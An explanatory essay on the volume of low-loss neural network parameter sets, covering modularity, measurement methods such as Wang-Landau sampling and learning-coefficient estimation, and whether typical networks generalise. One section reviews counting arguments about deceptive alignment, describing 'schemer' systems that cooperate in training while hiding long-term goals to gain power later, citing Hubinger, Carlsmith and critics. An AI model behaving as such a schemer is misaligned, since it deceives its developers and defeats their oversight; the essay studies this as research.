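The online essay *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* starts with two electronic components in a row, trained together so that the whole circuit passes on a 0 or a 1 unchanged. At the input, voltages up to 1.2 mean 0, and voltages from 3.5 to 5 mean 1. The components could use a different code between them, such as voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 for 0 and voltages from 2.6 to 3.8 for 1. The interface is the list of acceptable voltages for each value.

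Once we fix the interface, the components no longer constrain each other. The first can have any parameters that turn acceptable inputs into acceptable middle voltages, and the second can have any that turn those voltages into acceptable outputs. The number of working settings for the whole circuit is therefore a product, and the entropies add:

S = S₁ + S₂

The essay predicts, as an educated guess, that training will end with an interface for which this sum is close to its maximum.

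Suppose that the middle interface can be loose, with wide ranges of acceptable voltages, or tight, with narrow ones. A narrow range is harder for the first component to hit but easier for the second to read. With invented counts, this gives:

| Interface | Working settings, first component | Working settings, second component | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10²¹ |
| Tight | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 10²³ |

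The tight interface has the higher count, by 100 to 1, although the loose interface gives the first component more freedom. Engineers often choose tight interfaces too, because a component that cleans up its signal protects the next one from noise. But different counts would favour the loose interface, and the essay doesn't calculate the counts for any real network.

The entropies add only if the two components' parameters are independent under the reference measure, as they are under the usual initialisation. Even then, the choice of measure can change which interface has the larger volume. Squeezing a wide range of voltages into a narrow one takes a steep response, which may require large weights. If the tight interface needed eight weights to take values half as probable as the others, its volume would fall by a factor of 256, and the loose interface would have about 2.6 times the volume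 of the tight one.

The interface with the largest sum also need not be typical. Suppose there are 1,000 other interfaces with 10²¹ working settings each, and few settings satisfy more than one of them. Together they have about 10²⁴ settings, ten times as many as the tight interface, so most working circuits use one of these other interfaces. The argument also assumes a boundary between the components. Any working circuit has an interface at that boundary, namely whatever voltages the first component produces. The count can therefore favour one interface over another, but it doesn't show that a network will divide into modules.

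### Compression and spare weights

Another argument for modularity relies on compression. A network that computes an intermediate result once and reuses it needs fewer weights than one that computes it separately for each use. The unused weights can vary without raising the loss, so the compressed network is in a broader low-loss region, like the networks with idle neurons in singular learning theory. If the reused part passes on only a little information, that part looks like a module.

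Compression doesn't always favour separate parts, though. If two tasks use the same intermediate result, a network that kept the tasks separate would have to compute it twice instead of sharing the weights that compute it.

Counting free weights also ignores how tightly the data constrain the others. Suppose two solutions have 20 weights each. Solution C leaves 12 of them free, but each of the other eight can vary only within a range of 0.01. Solution D leaves ten free, and each of the other ten can vary within a range of 0.1. If the free weights all have a range of 1, C has a volume of 10⁻¹⁶ and D has a volume of 10⁻¹⁰, so D is a million times larger despite having fewer free weights. If the loss rises quadratically in the constrained directions, C would become the larger one only if the loss tolerance were more than a million times smaller.

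Large networks may have hardly any free weights. In the discussion of *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, one commenter argued that training eventually uses all the spare capacity, because a network can always lower its loss slightly by memorising another fact. Symmetries such as reordering the neurons remain, but they exist whatever the network has learned, so they don't help to predict its structure. The commenter suggested looking instead at how freely the weights can vary on each training example. A circuit that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely on most inputs, because most inputs don't require that fact.

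This objection weakens the picture of large flat regions, but entropy still matters because typicality depends on the ratio of two volumes, and both can be tiny. A slight difference in width, compounded over millions of parameters, makes one volume vastly larger than the other. The bigger problem is that if every spare weight can lower the loss, two structures will rarely have exactly the same loss, and with enough data even a small difference in loss outweighs entropy.

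### How modular trained networks are

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measured modularity directly in the weights. The researchers divided the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups and calculated clusterability, the share of the total squared weight that connects neurons in the same group. Clusterability is 1 when the groups are completely separate and about 1/k when they are random. In a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, their clustering algorithm reached about 0.6 with two groups, compared with 0.5 for random groups. They describe such groups as highly enmeshed and report similar results for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The algorithm doesn't try every possible grouping, so the best one may score higher.

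Some of these tasks do have modular solutions. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with an extra reward for clusterability. It solved the task completely, and all its components split into fully separate groups. In the image classifiers trained this way, the circuits responsible for particular classes were smaller. The groups were no more specialised for particular tasks than groups in ordinary networks, so separating the weights is not enough to give each part a distinct function.

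These experiments test only the networks that training finds. Nobody sampled low-loss networks from the posterior and measured their clusterability, so the results don't show whether typical low-loss networks are modular. The results could look the same if most low-loss networks were modular but training found the rare ones that aren't.

A counting argument gives some reason to expect typical networks to be enmeshed by this measure. Between two layers of 100 neurons, each split into two equal groups, 5,000 weights cross from one group to the other. If modularity requires each of these weights to be less than a tenth of its usual size, a Gaussian initialisation meets the requirement with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰. Separate groups would need a large advantage in volume or loss elsewhere to compensate. But researchers can also look for modules outside the weights. In Murfet and Troiani's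 work, the curvature of the loss reflects a program's separate handling of two groups of inputs.

### More ways to have the wrong goal

The argument about hidden goals has the same form as the case for structure B, in which each variant was rare but there were many variants. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that training is so thorough that any successful system must understand exactly what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of system that would behave identically in training, naming them after Christians who follow the Bible for different reasons:

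- A Christ has the same goals as God.
- A Luther has the goal of following whatever the Bible says.
- A Pascal wants something else and obeys because he expects to be punished otherwise.

There is only one way to be a Christ and a few ways to be a Luther. But a Pascal can want almost anything, such as gold coins or stamps, as long as he wants it over the long term and therefore has a reason to cooperate for now. Hubinger concludes that Pascals are the most numerous.

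Hubinger also puts the argument in terms of description length. All three systems need a model of the world and a way to plan, so he treats those parts as equal and compares only the goals. A goal such as collecting gold coins takes few bits to specify, while an exact copy of the developers' wishes takes more bits the more complicated those wishes are. He describes the difference as the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". A difference of 10 bits gives systems with hidden goals about 1,000 times the weight of the others, and a difference of 10,000 bits gives them about 10³⁰¹⁰ times the weight. He says the real number is unclear.

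Hubinger names one bias that would make Pascals less likely, a preference for fast algorithms. A Pascal needs extra computation to work out that obedience serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this preference is strong, because the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. He relies on a vague counting argument, which he admits is unprincipled: many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. He doesn't accept the stricter argument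 that training will probably produce a schemer simply because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. In his example, a man who lives near ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it.

A huge numerical advantage may also be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. Carlsmith argues that if each step of gradient descent at least halves the possibilities, the benefit of avoiding scheming only has to justify 100 extra steps, in a training run that might have more than a million. A free energy calculation gives a similar result. The ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ is an entropy advantage of ln 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 69, which a loss difference of 0.00007 per example cancels when T = 1 and there are a million training examples. Schemers might have a loss that much higher if the computation they spend on scheming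 could have improved their performance.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the trade-off between loss and degeneracy to a case where the losses differ. The posterior may favour a misaligned solution that is simpler but less accurate than the aligned one, until there is enough data for the posterior to switch. In Hubinger's case the two systems behave identically in training, so more data of the same kind would never produce this switch. If the system with the hidden goal also had a lower learning coefficient, more data would increase its advantage. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present their case as a theoretical possibility and don't measure the volume of either solution.

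### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network saw 992 problems in training. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on almost every other problem, but the trained network generalised.

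Badly generalising networks do exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training set but fail on other data. In one case, these networks scored below 53% on the test set, even though they were close in parameter space to a network found by SGD that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope attribute the flaw in the counting argument for scheming to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some of them. These probabilities depend on how one divides the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or doesn't, any event has a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

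They also object to treating a goal as a separate part that one could replace without changing the rest of the system. In their view, a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular contexts, and a goal is a summary of the resulting behaviour. A fully replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep knowledge that might serve any possible goal instead of specialising in the one it has.

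The argument about hidden goals therefore depends partly on modularity. If a goal is a module with a small interface, its content can vary while the world model and the planner stay the same, so goals can be counted separately. If the goal is spread through the whole network, changing it also changes many other weights, and we can infer little about volume from the number of possible goals. The enmeshed weights that Golechha and colleagues found are consistent with this objection but don't settle it, because a goal could be a separate part of the computation without having its own group of weights.

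### Counting programs instead of functions

The main answer to the parody is that it should count parameter settings or programs, not functions. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of simplicity bias, that the computer ignores any leftover bits in a program, and that every program is 100,000 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 200 bits, which leaves 99,800 free. A program that memorises the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits for the table and, say, another 200 for the code that reads it, which leaves about 85,600 free. Some of those free bits could determine the answers to new problems, which allows a vast number of different overfitting functions. But all of these functions together have at most 2⁸⁵⁶⁰⁰ programs, while the general rule has 2⁹⁹⁸⁰⁰.

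Counting in this way predicts that the network will learn to add, but it could still favour hidden goals. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A program that reads its goal from whatever bits come next is short, and most of the goals it could read are not the intended one. Byrnes accepts that scheming takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it. He also assumes that the system can already plan long-term and deceive, which random networks cannot do.

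Another commenter doubted this argument because training often removes unwanted behaviour more easily than the argument implies. In one experiment, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although many strange strategies would have fitted those episodes too. Byrnes replied that such an agent was far from being able to scheme. For a system that can scheme, every long-term goal is compatible with every training example, because behaving well is the best way to pursue any of those goals. More varied examples therefore can't separate the intended goal from the others.

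Counting programs also requires a choice of measure, and different measures can give opposite results for the same programs. Suppose that hidden goals outweigh the intended goal by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1, under a measure that depends only on program length. If the measure also halves a program's weight for each extra step of computation, and scheming takes 15 extra steps, the intended goal outweighs hidden goals by 32 to 1.

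*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the same problem. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random within the disc.

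One commenter answered by specifying a measure that gives equal weight to every possible parameter setting of an enormous transformer at a fixed precision. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, and the commenter expected only a vanishing fraction of those systems to be friendly. The essay's writer considered this a more reasonable starting point but doubted how much it revealed about training. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. The writer's objection concerns how far selection departs from the commenter's reference measure, though neither of them calculated a volume.

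The initialisation distribution is a natural measure for both disputes, and researchers can sample from it. In the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger said he would be happy to count over real parameter space, but that nobody understood it well enough to do so effectively.

The closest measurements concern overfitting. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around individual networks and found it was smaller around those that generalised badly. This supports the claim that the parody argument about overfitting counts the wrong things. The result doesn't carry over to hidden goals, because a system with a hidden goal could do well on every ordinary test. No measurement yet compares the total volumes of systems with hidden and intended goals, or of modular and enmeshed networks. Estimating the volume around one example of each would leave out the number of variants, which the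 argument for hidden goals relies on.

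## How the volume of a set of networks is measured

Measuring volumes could settle many arguments about typical networks, but the volumes are usually far too small to estimate by simple sampling. Researchers therefore use several methods from statistical physics and Bayesian statistics. Some measure the total volume of networks with a given property, while others measure only the volume around one trained network.

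### Guess and Check

The simplest method is Guess and Check, which draws random networks and keeps those with low loss. The networks it keeps are fair samples of the low-loss set, so if 30 out of 100 of them have some structure, 30% is an unbiased estimate of that structure's share of the low-loss volume. The fraction of all draws that are kept also estimates the volume of the whole low-loss set.

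The number of random draws that Guess and Check needs climbs steeply with the number of examples and classes. If a network's answers were independent guesses, it would fit 32 examples with two classes about once in 4.3 billion draws. With ten classes it would take about 10³² draws, and with 600 examples and ten classes about 10⁶⁰⁰. Real data takes fewer draws than this because random networks tend to compute simple functions, but the increase is still steep. Pakman and colleagues note that earlier Guess and Check experiments by Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples and two classes for this reason.

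### Wang-Landau sampling

In 2001 the physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way to estimate the density of states g, the number of settings at each value of some quantity. Suppose that a million settings of a network make five training errors and only a thousand make none. A random walk through the settings would spend 1,000 times as long at five errors. If each setting had a weight of 1/g, the walk would spend equal time at both values. Nobody knows g in advance, so the method builds up an estimate during the walk:

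1. Set g to 1 for every value, and set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718.
2. Propose a new setting by flipping a few weights. Accept it with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), where "old" and "new" are the values before and after the flip.
3. Multiply g at the current value by f and add one visit to a histogram, even if the walk stayed where it was.
4. When the histogram is nearly flat, clear it and replace f by its square root. A common rule is that every value must have at least 80% of the average number of visits.
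5. Repeat until f is almost 1.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to values it has just visited, which pushes it towards rare ones. As f shrinks, the corrections get smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after halving ln f 17 times, from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

The result is correct only up to a constant factor. Mele and colleagues fixed this factor for binary networks by covering every possible number of training errors and scaling the counts of settings to add up to the total, 2^N. Pakman and colleagues tracked training and test accuracy together, which made the full range too large to cover. They covered only the six highest training scores and a band of test accuracy about ten percentage points wide, so their volumes are only relative to one another.

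They also used a version called replica exchange, which cuts the range into overlapping windows and runs a separate walk in each. Two walks in the same overlap can swap networks, which helps networks move across the whole range. The experimenter then shifts the separate curves of log g up or down until they match in the overlaps.

Even so, the method is slow, because every step requires computing the network's accuracy on all the training and test images. Runs with 300 or 600 training images and 76,000 to 152,000 weights of ±1 took 274 to 645 hours on four or six graphics processors. Pakman and colleagues used these runs to show that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

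A flat histogram shows that the walk has visited every value about equally often, but not that it has found every region with a given value. If two structures have the same accuracy and no easy path connects them, a walk could miss one and still look finished. Accuracy also doesn't identify a structure. In principle, an order parameter could replace test accuracy, and g would then give the volume of each structure directly. It would have to be quick to calculate, since each walk took at least 400 million steps in the larger experiments.

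### Estimating the learning coefficient

For continuous weights, the usual instrument is Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with added noise. The method that Lau and colleagues introduced starts at a trained network θ* and repeatedly changes the parameters by

Δθ = (ε/2) · [−nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ* − θ)] + noise of variance ε

Here ε is the step size and β = 1/T is the inverse temperature. The term with γ pulls the sampler back towards the trained network. The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so a step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The estimate of the LLC is

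λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(θ) over the samples − L(θ*)]

The method works because multiplying the samples' average excess loss in each direction by nβ gives that direction's contribution to λ. For example, the contribution is 1/2 in a direction where the loss rises quadratically.

Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate approaches the true coefficient as n grows, under the conditions of singular learning theory. For 10,000 examples, this makes nβ about 1,090. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that in practice researchers often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) set nβ to 30 and searched a grid of settings for a plateau where the estimate no longer depended on the step size. A plateau rules out one source of error, but the estimate can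 still depend on the temperature and the strength of the pull.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact dependence for a bowl-shaped loss. A direction with curvature c contributes

½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.495, close to the correct value of 0.5. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.25, and one with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.005, almost the same as a flat direction. If a network's curvatures fell into two groups, one large and one tiny, the exact values of nβ and γ wouldn't matter much. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and tiny curvatures in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Over part of the range they studied, raising nβ/γ tenfold made the bowl-shaped part of the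 estimate about four times as large. Estimates for two networks are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

The sampler also has to explore the right region. Ji and colleagues ran it with standard settings on the full model and five of its components, at four stages of training. None of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, and the weights typically moved by at least three times their normal size. At the smaller of two step sizes, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. They were negative because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test batch, which lowered the average loss below its starting value. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, with γ near 700,000, overwhelmed the data, so the sampler drew only from the Gaussian around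 the trained network.

To solve this, they defined the allowed region explicitly and used samplers that check each proposed move against the loss on the whole batch. They also set a convergence test in advance: four separate chains had to agree closely and contain enough independent samples. All 288 estimates in their main comparison at the end of training passed. In a sweep over temperatures, only 405 of 630 paired runs passed, and many of the failures were at the lowest temperatures, where the estimate should be closest to the true coefficient.

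The results are more encouraging for deep linear networks, whose LLCs can be calculated exactly. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of Langevin sampling that adjusts the step size for each parameter. No theorem explains this success, because the usual guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and the gradient of a deep linear network grows faster. Growth that fast can make a sampler diverge. If the total loss is w⁴ and the step size is 0.01, for example, a sampler that reaches w = 11 jumps to about −16, then to about 61, and never returns.

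Two networks with the same LLC can have very different volumes at any given tolerance, so even a perfect LLC estimate does not give the volume.

### Measuring along rays

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region around a trained network, which they call the anchor, without running a long chain. They pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, normally 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of predictions. For a network with N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. For a Gaussian reference measure, an integral of its density along the ray replaces r^N. The method counts a network only if the straight line to it from the anchor stays inside the region.

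Raising r to such a high power causes severe underestimates. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the others. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 0.1. But a random direction points partly along the narrow axes, so almost every ray ends at about 0.014. A typical ray is too short by a factor of about 7, which makes the volume too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. The average over all directions is still correct because a few rays are long enough to make up the difference, but these rays are so rare that no practical sample contains one.

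Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by preconditioning, which means drawing more rays in the flatter directions and correcting for the uneven sampling. For a perfect ellipsoid, the right preconditioner makes every ray give the exact volume. For large networks, they estimate flatness from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so when preconditioners give different estimates, the largest is almost certainly the best.

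For the same reason, their estimate for Pythia 31M, 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), is a lower bound on the probability, and nobody knows how far below the true value it is.

The method has also given some evidence about generalisation. Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" some of them by rewarding bad answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned networks fitted the training data but generalised worse, and their estimated volumes were smaller at the end of training. This was true with and without preconditioning, and when they measured the change in predictions only on clean training images. Earlier in training, the poisoned networks had larger estimated volumes, probably because poisoning slowed learning. Both estimates are lower bounds with unknown errors, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

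The ray method and the LLC also give conflicting results about flat directions. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the permitted change in predictions for Pythia 31M, the estimated volume grew roughly as that change raised to the power N/2, as it would for a bowl with no flat directions. LLC estimates are usually well below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian measure, which cuts off flat directions.

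### Volume at a distance

A single volume doesn't show how far the other good networks are from a trained one. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measured local entropy at a series of fixed distances from networks with about 2,500 parameters, trained on 512 examples. At each distance they averaged e^(−100L) over all directions, where L is the loss, including a small penalty on large weights.

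Good directions are too rare for uniform sampling, so Bae and Jeong used sequential Monte Carlo. It starts with a pool of random directions and no penalty for training error. At each stage it raises the penalty slightly, copies directions with low error, drops those with high error, and nudges the rest at random. Each increase in the penalty multiplies a direction's sampling weight by some factor, and the product of the average factors from all the stages gives the volume. As a check, they applied the method to perceptrons with 40, 80, 160 and 320 weights. As the perceptrons grew, the results moved steadily towards the replica calculation for infinitely large ones.

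In the larger networks, local entropy fell most sharply close to the trained solution, and the fall was steeper when similar inputs had different labels. After adjusting for distance, the contraction first became stronger and then weaker. In a bowl with fixed curvature, it could only stay the same or weaken, because the samples shift towards flatter directions farther out. The curvature at a trained network therefore can't predict how much low-loss volume lies at larger distances. With random labels, the effective volume even grew with distance over some range, but this did not happen when the networks learned to tell pairs of real digits apart. This difference is another reason to be cautious about applying results on random patterns to real data.

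### What a fair test needs

To test whether most low-loss networks for a task have structure A rather than structure B, an experimenter has to state the reference measure and then use a sampler based on it. The choice matters because a modest change to the measure reversed the ranking in the example with 100 binary weights. LLC estimation adds a Gaussian centred on the trained network, so it can describe the region around one solution but doesn't sample from the initialisation distribution.

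An order parameter must separate the two structures, and the experimenter must choose its cut-off before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who tries many measures can easily find a difference by chance. If A and B are equally common, someone who tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

The structures should also have the same loss, because a difference in loss could hide or imitate an advantage in volume.

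Convergence is harder to establish. The usual tests compare several chains, but chains that all start in one region can give the same results and still miss another region. In the teacher-student experiments, for example, some samplers found the specialised solution only when they started near it. Some runs should therefore start from A and others from B. If they end with the same distribution of the order parameter, the starting point no longer matters. If every run stays in its original structure, the runs don't show which structure is typical, and the experimenter has to calculate the free energies another way.

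The result also has to hold as networks get wider, because both the volume of a structure and the number of its variants can change with width.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, a student with two tanh neurons learns from a teacher with one. The claim is that most low-loss students leave one neuron idle instead of using both. The order parameter is the smaller of the two squared outgoing weights, divided by their sum. A student is classed as idle if this value is below 0.1 and as shared otherwise. With Gaussian initialisation, 41% of random students are idle before any training data are used.

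Thermodynamic integration can find the free energy of each region even if no sampler ever crosses between them. As β rises from 0 to 1, the logarithm of a region's weight falls at a rate equal to its average total loss, an identity that *Closing the Evidence Gap* (2025) states in Bayesian terms. Adding up these averages gives

F = −ln(share of the reference measure) + ∫₀¹ ⟨nL⟩ dβ

where ⟨nL⟩ is the average total loss of samples from the region at inverse temperature β. The experimenter runs a sampler in each region at several temperatures and rejects any move that crosses the cut-off. The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel, an advantage that *exaPD* (2025) exploits in calculations for solids and liquids. With invented measurements, the results might be:

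| β | Average total loss, idle | Average total loss, shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 105 | 122 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 87 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 56 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

Integrating the difference with the trapezoidal rule gives 8.1. Idle students started with a slightly smaller share of the reference measure, which reduces their advantage by ln(59/41) ≈ 0.4. The free energy of the shared region is therefore about 7.7 higher, and idle students are a little over 2,000 times as probable. Both structures can fit the data perfectly, so the gap reflects the volume around good solutions, not a difference in the best possible loss.

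The total depends on how the temperatures are spaced. Leaving out the rows for 0.05 and 0.1 would lower it to 6.7 and change the odds by a factor of four. The Bennett acceptance ratio and its extension to many states, which *Free energy Estimation on Any State Space* (2026) reviews, avoid this error by combining the samples from different temperatures directly.

To check convergence, the experimenter can do two sets of runs in each region, one cooled from random students and the other heated from a perfect solution built by hand. If the two sets give different average losses at the same temperature, the calculation has not converged and can't be used to test the claim. If they agree, and the shared region has the lower free energy by more than the sampling error, the claim is false for this network.

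It could also be true for two neurons but false for wide students. A student with two neurons has two choices for the neuron that works alone and one pair that can share the work. A student with 10,000 neurons has about 5,000 pairs for each neuron. This increase in the ratio of pairs to neurons adds ln 9,999 ≈ 9.2 to the entropy of sharing relative to working alone, which is more than the gap of 7.7. If nothing else changed with width, students in which a pair shares the work would outnumber those with a single working neuron by about 4 to 1.

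## Do typical low-loss networks generalise?

The claim that typical low-loss networks generalise has been tested more directly than any other claim about them. In the image experiments below, random networks that fitted the training data did much better than chance on test data. Researchers disagree about whether these random networks do as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

### The first comparison

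In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed what they called the volume hypothesis and tested it with Guess and Check. They used LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 parameters. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from 2 to 32 training images. Guess and Check drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

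The random networks that fitted the training images had test accuracy similar to networks trained with SGD and clearly beat linear models, even though a network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues concluded that neural networks can generalise without gradient descent, at least when data are scarce.

This result depends on how they grouped the networks. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so they normalised the weights before calculating the loss. They then compared random and trained networks within narrow bands of normalised loss. In the slides for a talk about the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that SGD would do "much much better" without the bands, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have a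 higher loss. The parity therefore holds between networks of equal normalised loss, but not between a trained network and a typical network with no training errors.

For larger training sets, they replaced Guess and Check with other methods that use no gradients, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But these methods don't sample from the reference measure, and according to the slides, this part of the work does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

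### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the initialisation had put the trained networks at a disadvantage. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual practice of making the initial weights smaller in wider layers, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's average stayed about the same because, biases aside, rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

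Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its slope are close to zero as soon as the network gets every training image right. Training then almost stops, even though some images are only just on the correct side of the boundary. With smaller weights, the slope at that point is still large enough for SGD to keep widening the margins.

In another test, Peleg and Hein took 500 networks from Guess and Check, all with perfect training accuracy, and continued training them with SGD. Their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Nearly all improved, so SGD moved them from typical solutions to rarer ones that generalise better.

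Part of this improvement could come from the lower loss. In the binary perceptron, solutions that are rare among all those without training errors can be typical among those with low cross-entropy. But Peleg and Hein also examined SGD networks after a single pass through the training images, when their normalised losses were about the same as those of random networks, and the SGD networks were still more accurate.

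Peleg and Hein also disputed Chiang and colleagues' finding that wider networks generalise better under Guess and Check at the same normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues had normalised the output by dividing it by the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. This product is only a loose upper bound on how steeply the output can change, and it is looser for some widths than for others. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image, and wider random networks then did worse at equal loss. To avoid depending on the choice of normalisation, they based their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data.

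On this measure, widening LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters steadily improved SGD and left Guess and Check almost unchanged. The share of random draws that fitted the training images hardly changed either. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse in every case, while SGD stayed about the same or got worse. Two other architectures showed the same patterns. Most of these experiments used at most 32 training images, but for the digits 0 and 7 the patterns held with 128.

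### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Two studies by physicists suggest the opposite. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) trained networks to tell which of two interleaved spirals a point belongs to, using 20 points from each. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, giving 116 to 258 parameters. The reference measure was uniform, with each parameter between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of neurons per layer.

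Zhang used Wang-Landau sampling to calculate the average test accuracy of all networks with a given training loss. It was between 83% and 87%, while networks trained to the same loss with Adam scored between 71% and 78%. The typical networks scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points. Differences in loss do not explain this gap, because even the trained networks with the lowest loss, at 78%, did worse than the typical networks with the highest loss, at 83%.

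Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the method to larger problems, using molecular simulation to explore the parameter space. They studied four tasks:

- telling apart the two arms of the spiral, again with 40 points
- predicting house prices with a network of 6,661 parameters
- classifying MNIST digits with 362 parameters and 250 training images
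- telling deer from frogs in CIFAR-10, with a ResNet of 43,604 parameters and 2,500 training images.

At equal training loss, the highest-entropy networks generally matched or beat those trained with SGD. On MNIST they scored about 76%, against 68% for SGD. The advantage shrank as the networks got wider and disappeared at a width of 1,000. The abstract of the published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

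Poor SGD training can distort such comparisons. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, a poor choice of initial weights lowered SGD's score by about 13 points, which is more than the typical networks' lead in either study. Zhang doesn't describe the initial weights, so part of the gap on the spiral may reflect poor training, but Pakman and colleagues describe the SGD baselines in the later study as highly optimised.

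### From 30 to 600 images

Peleg and Hein had mostly used tiny training sets, and Yang and colleagues had used larger ones, so Pakman and colleagues suggested that SGD's advantage depends on the amount of data. They tested this with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1. The base model had 75,958 weights, the wider model had 151,862, and the deeper model had an extra convolutional layer.

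Among the networks with no training errors, they looked for the test accuracy with the largest volume, which is the score that a random sample would almost certainly get. They compared it with networks trained by BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a continuous copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute the output. The trained networks came in two kinds, one using small batches (SGD) and one using the whole training set at every step (GD). For the base model on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

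| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | SGD's lead | GD | GD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 | 58.7% | 30.2 |
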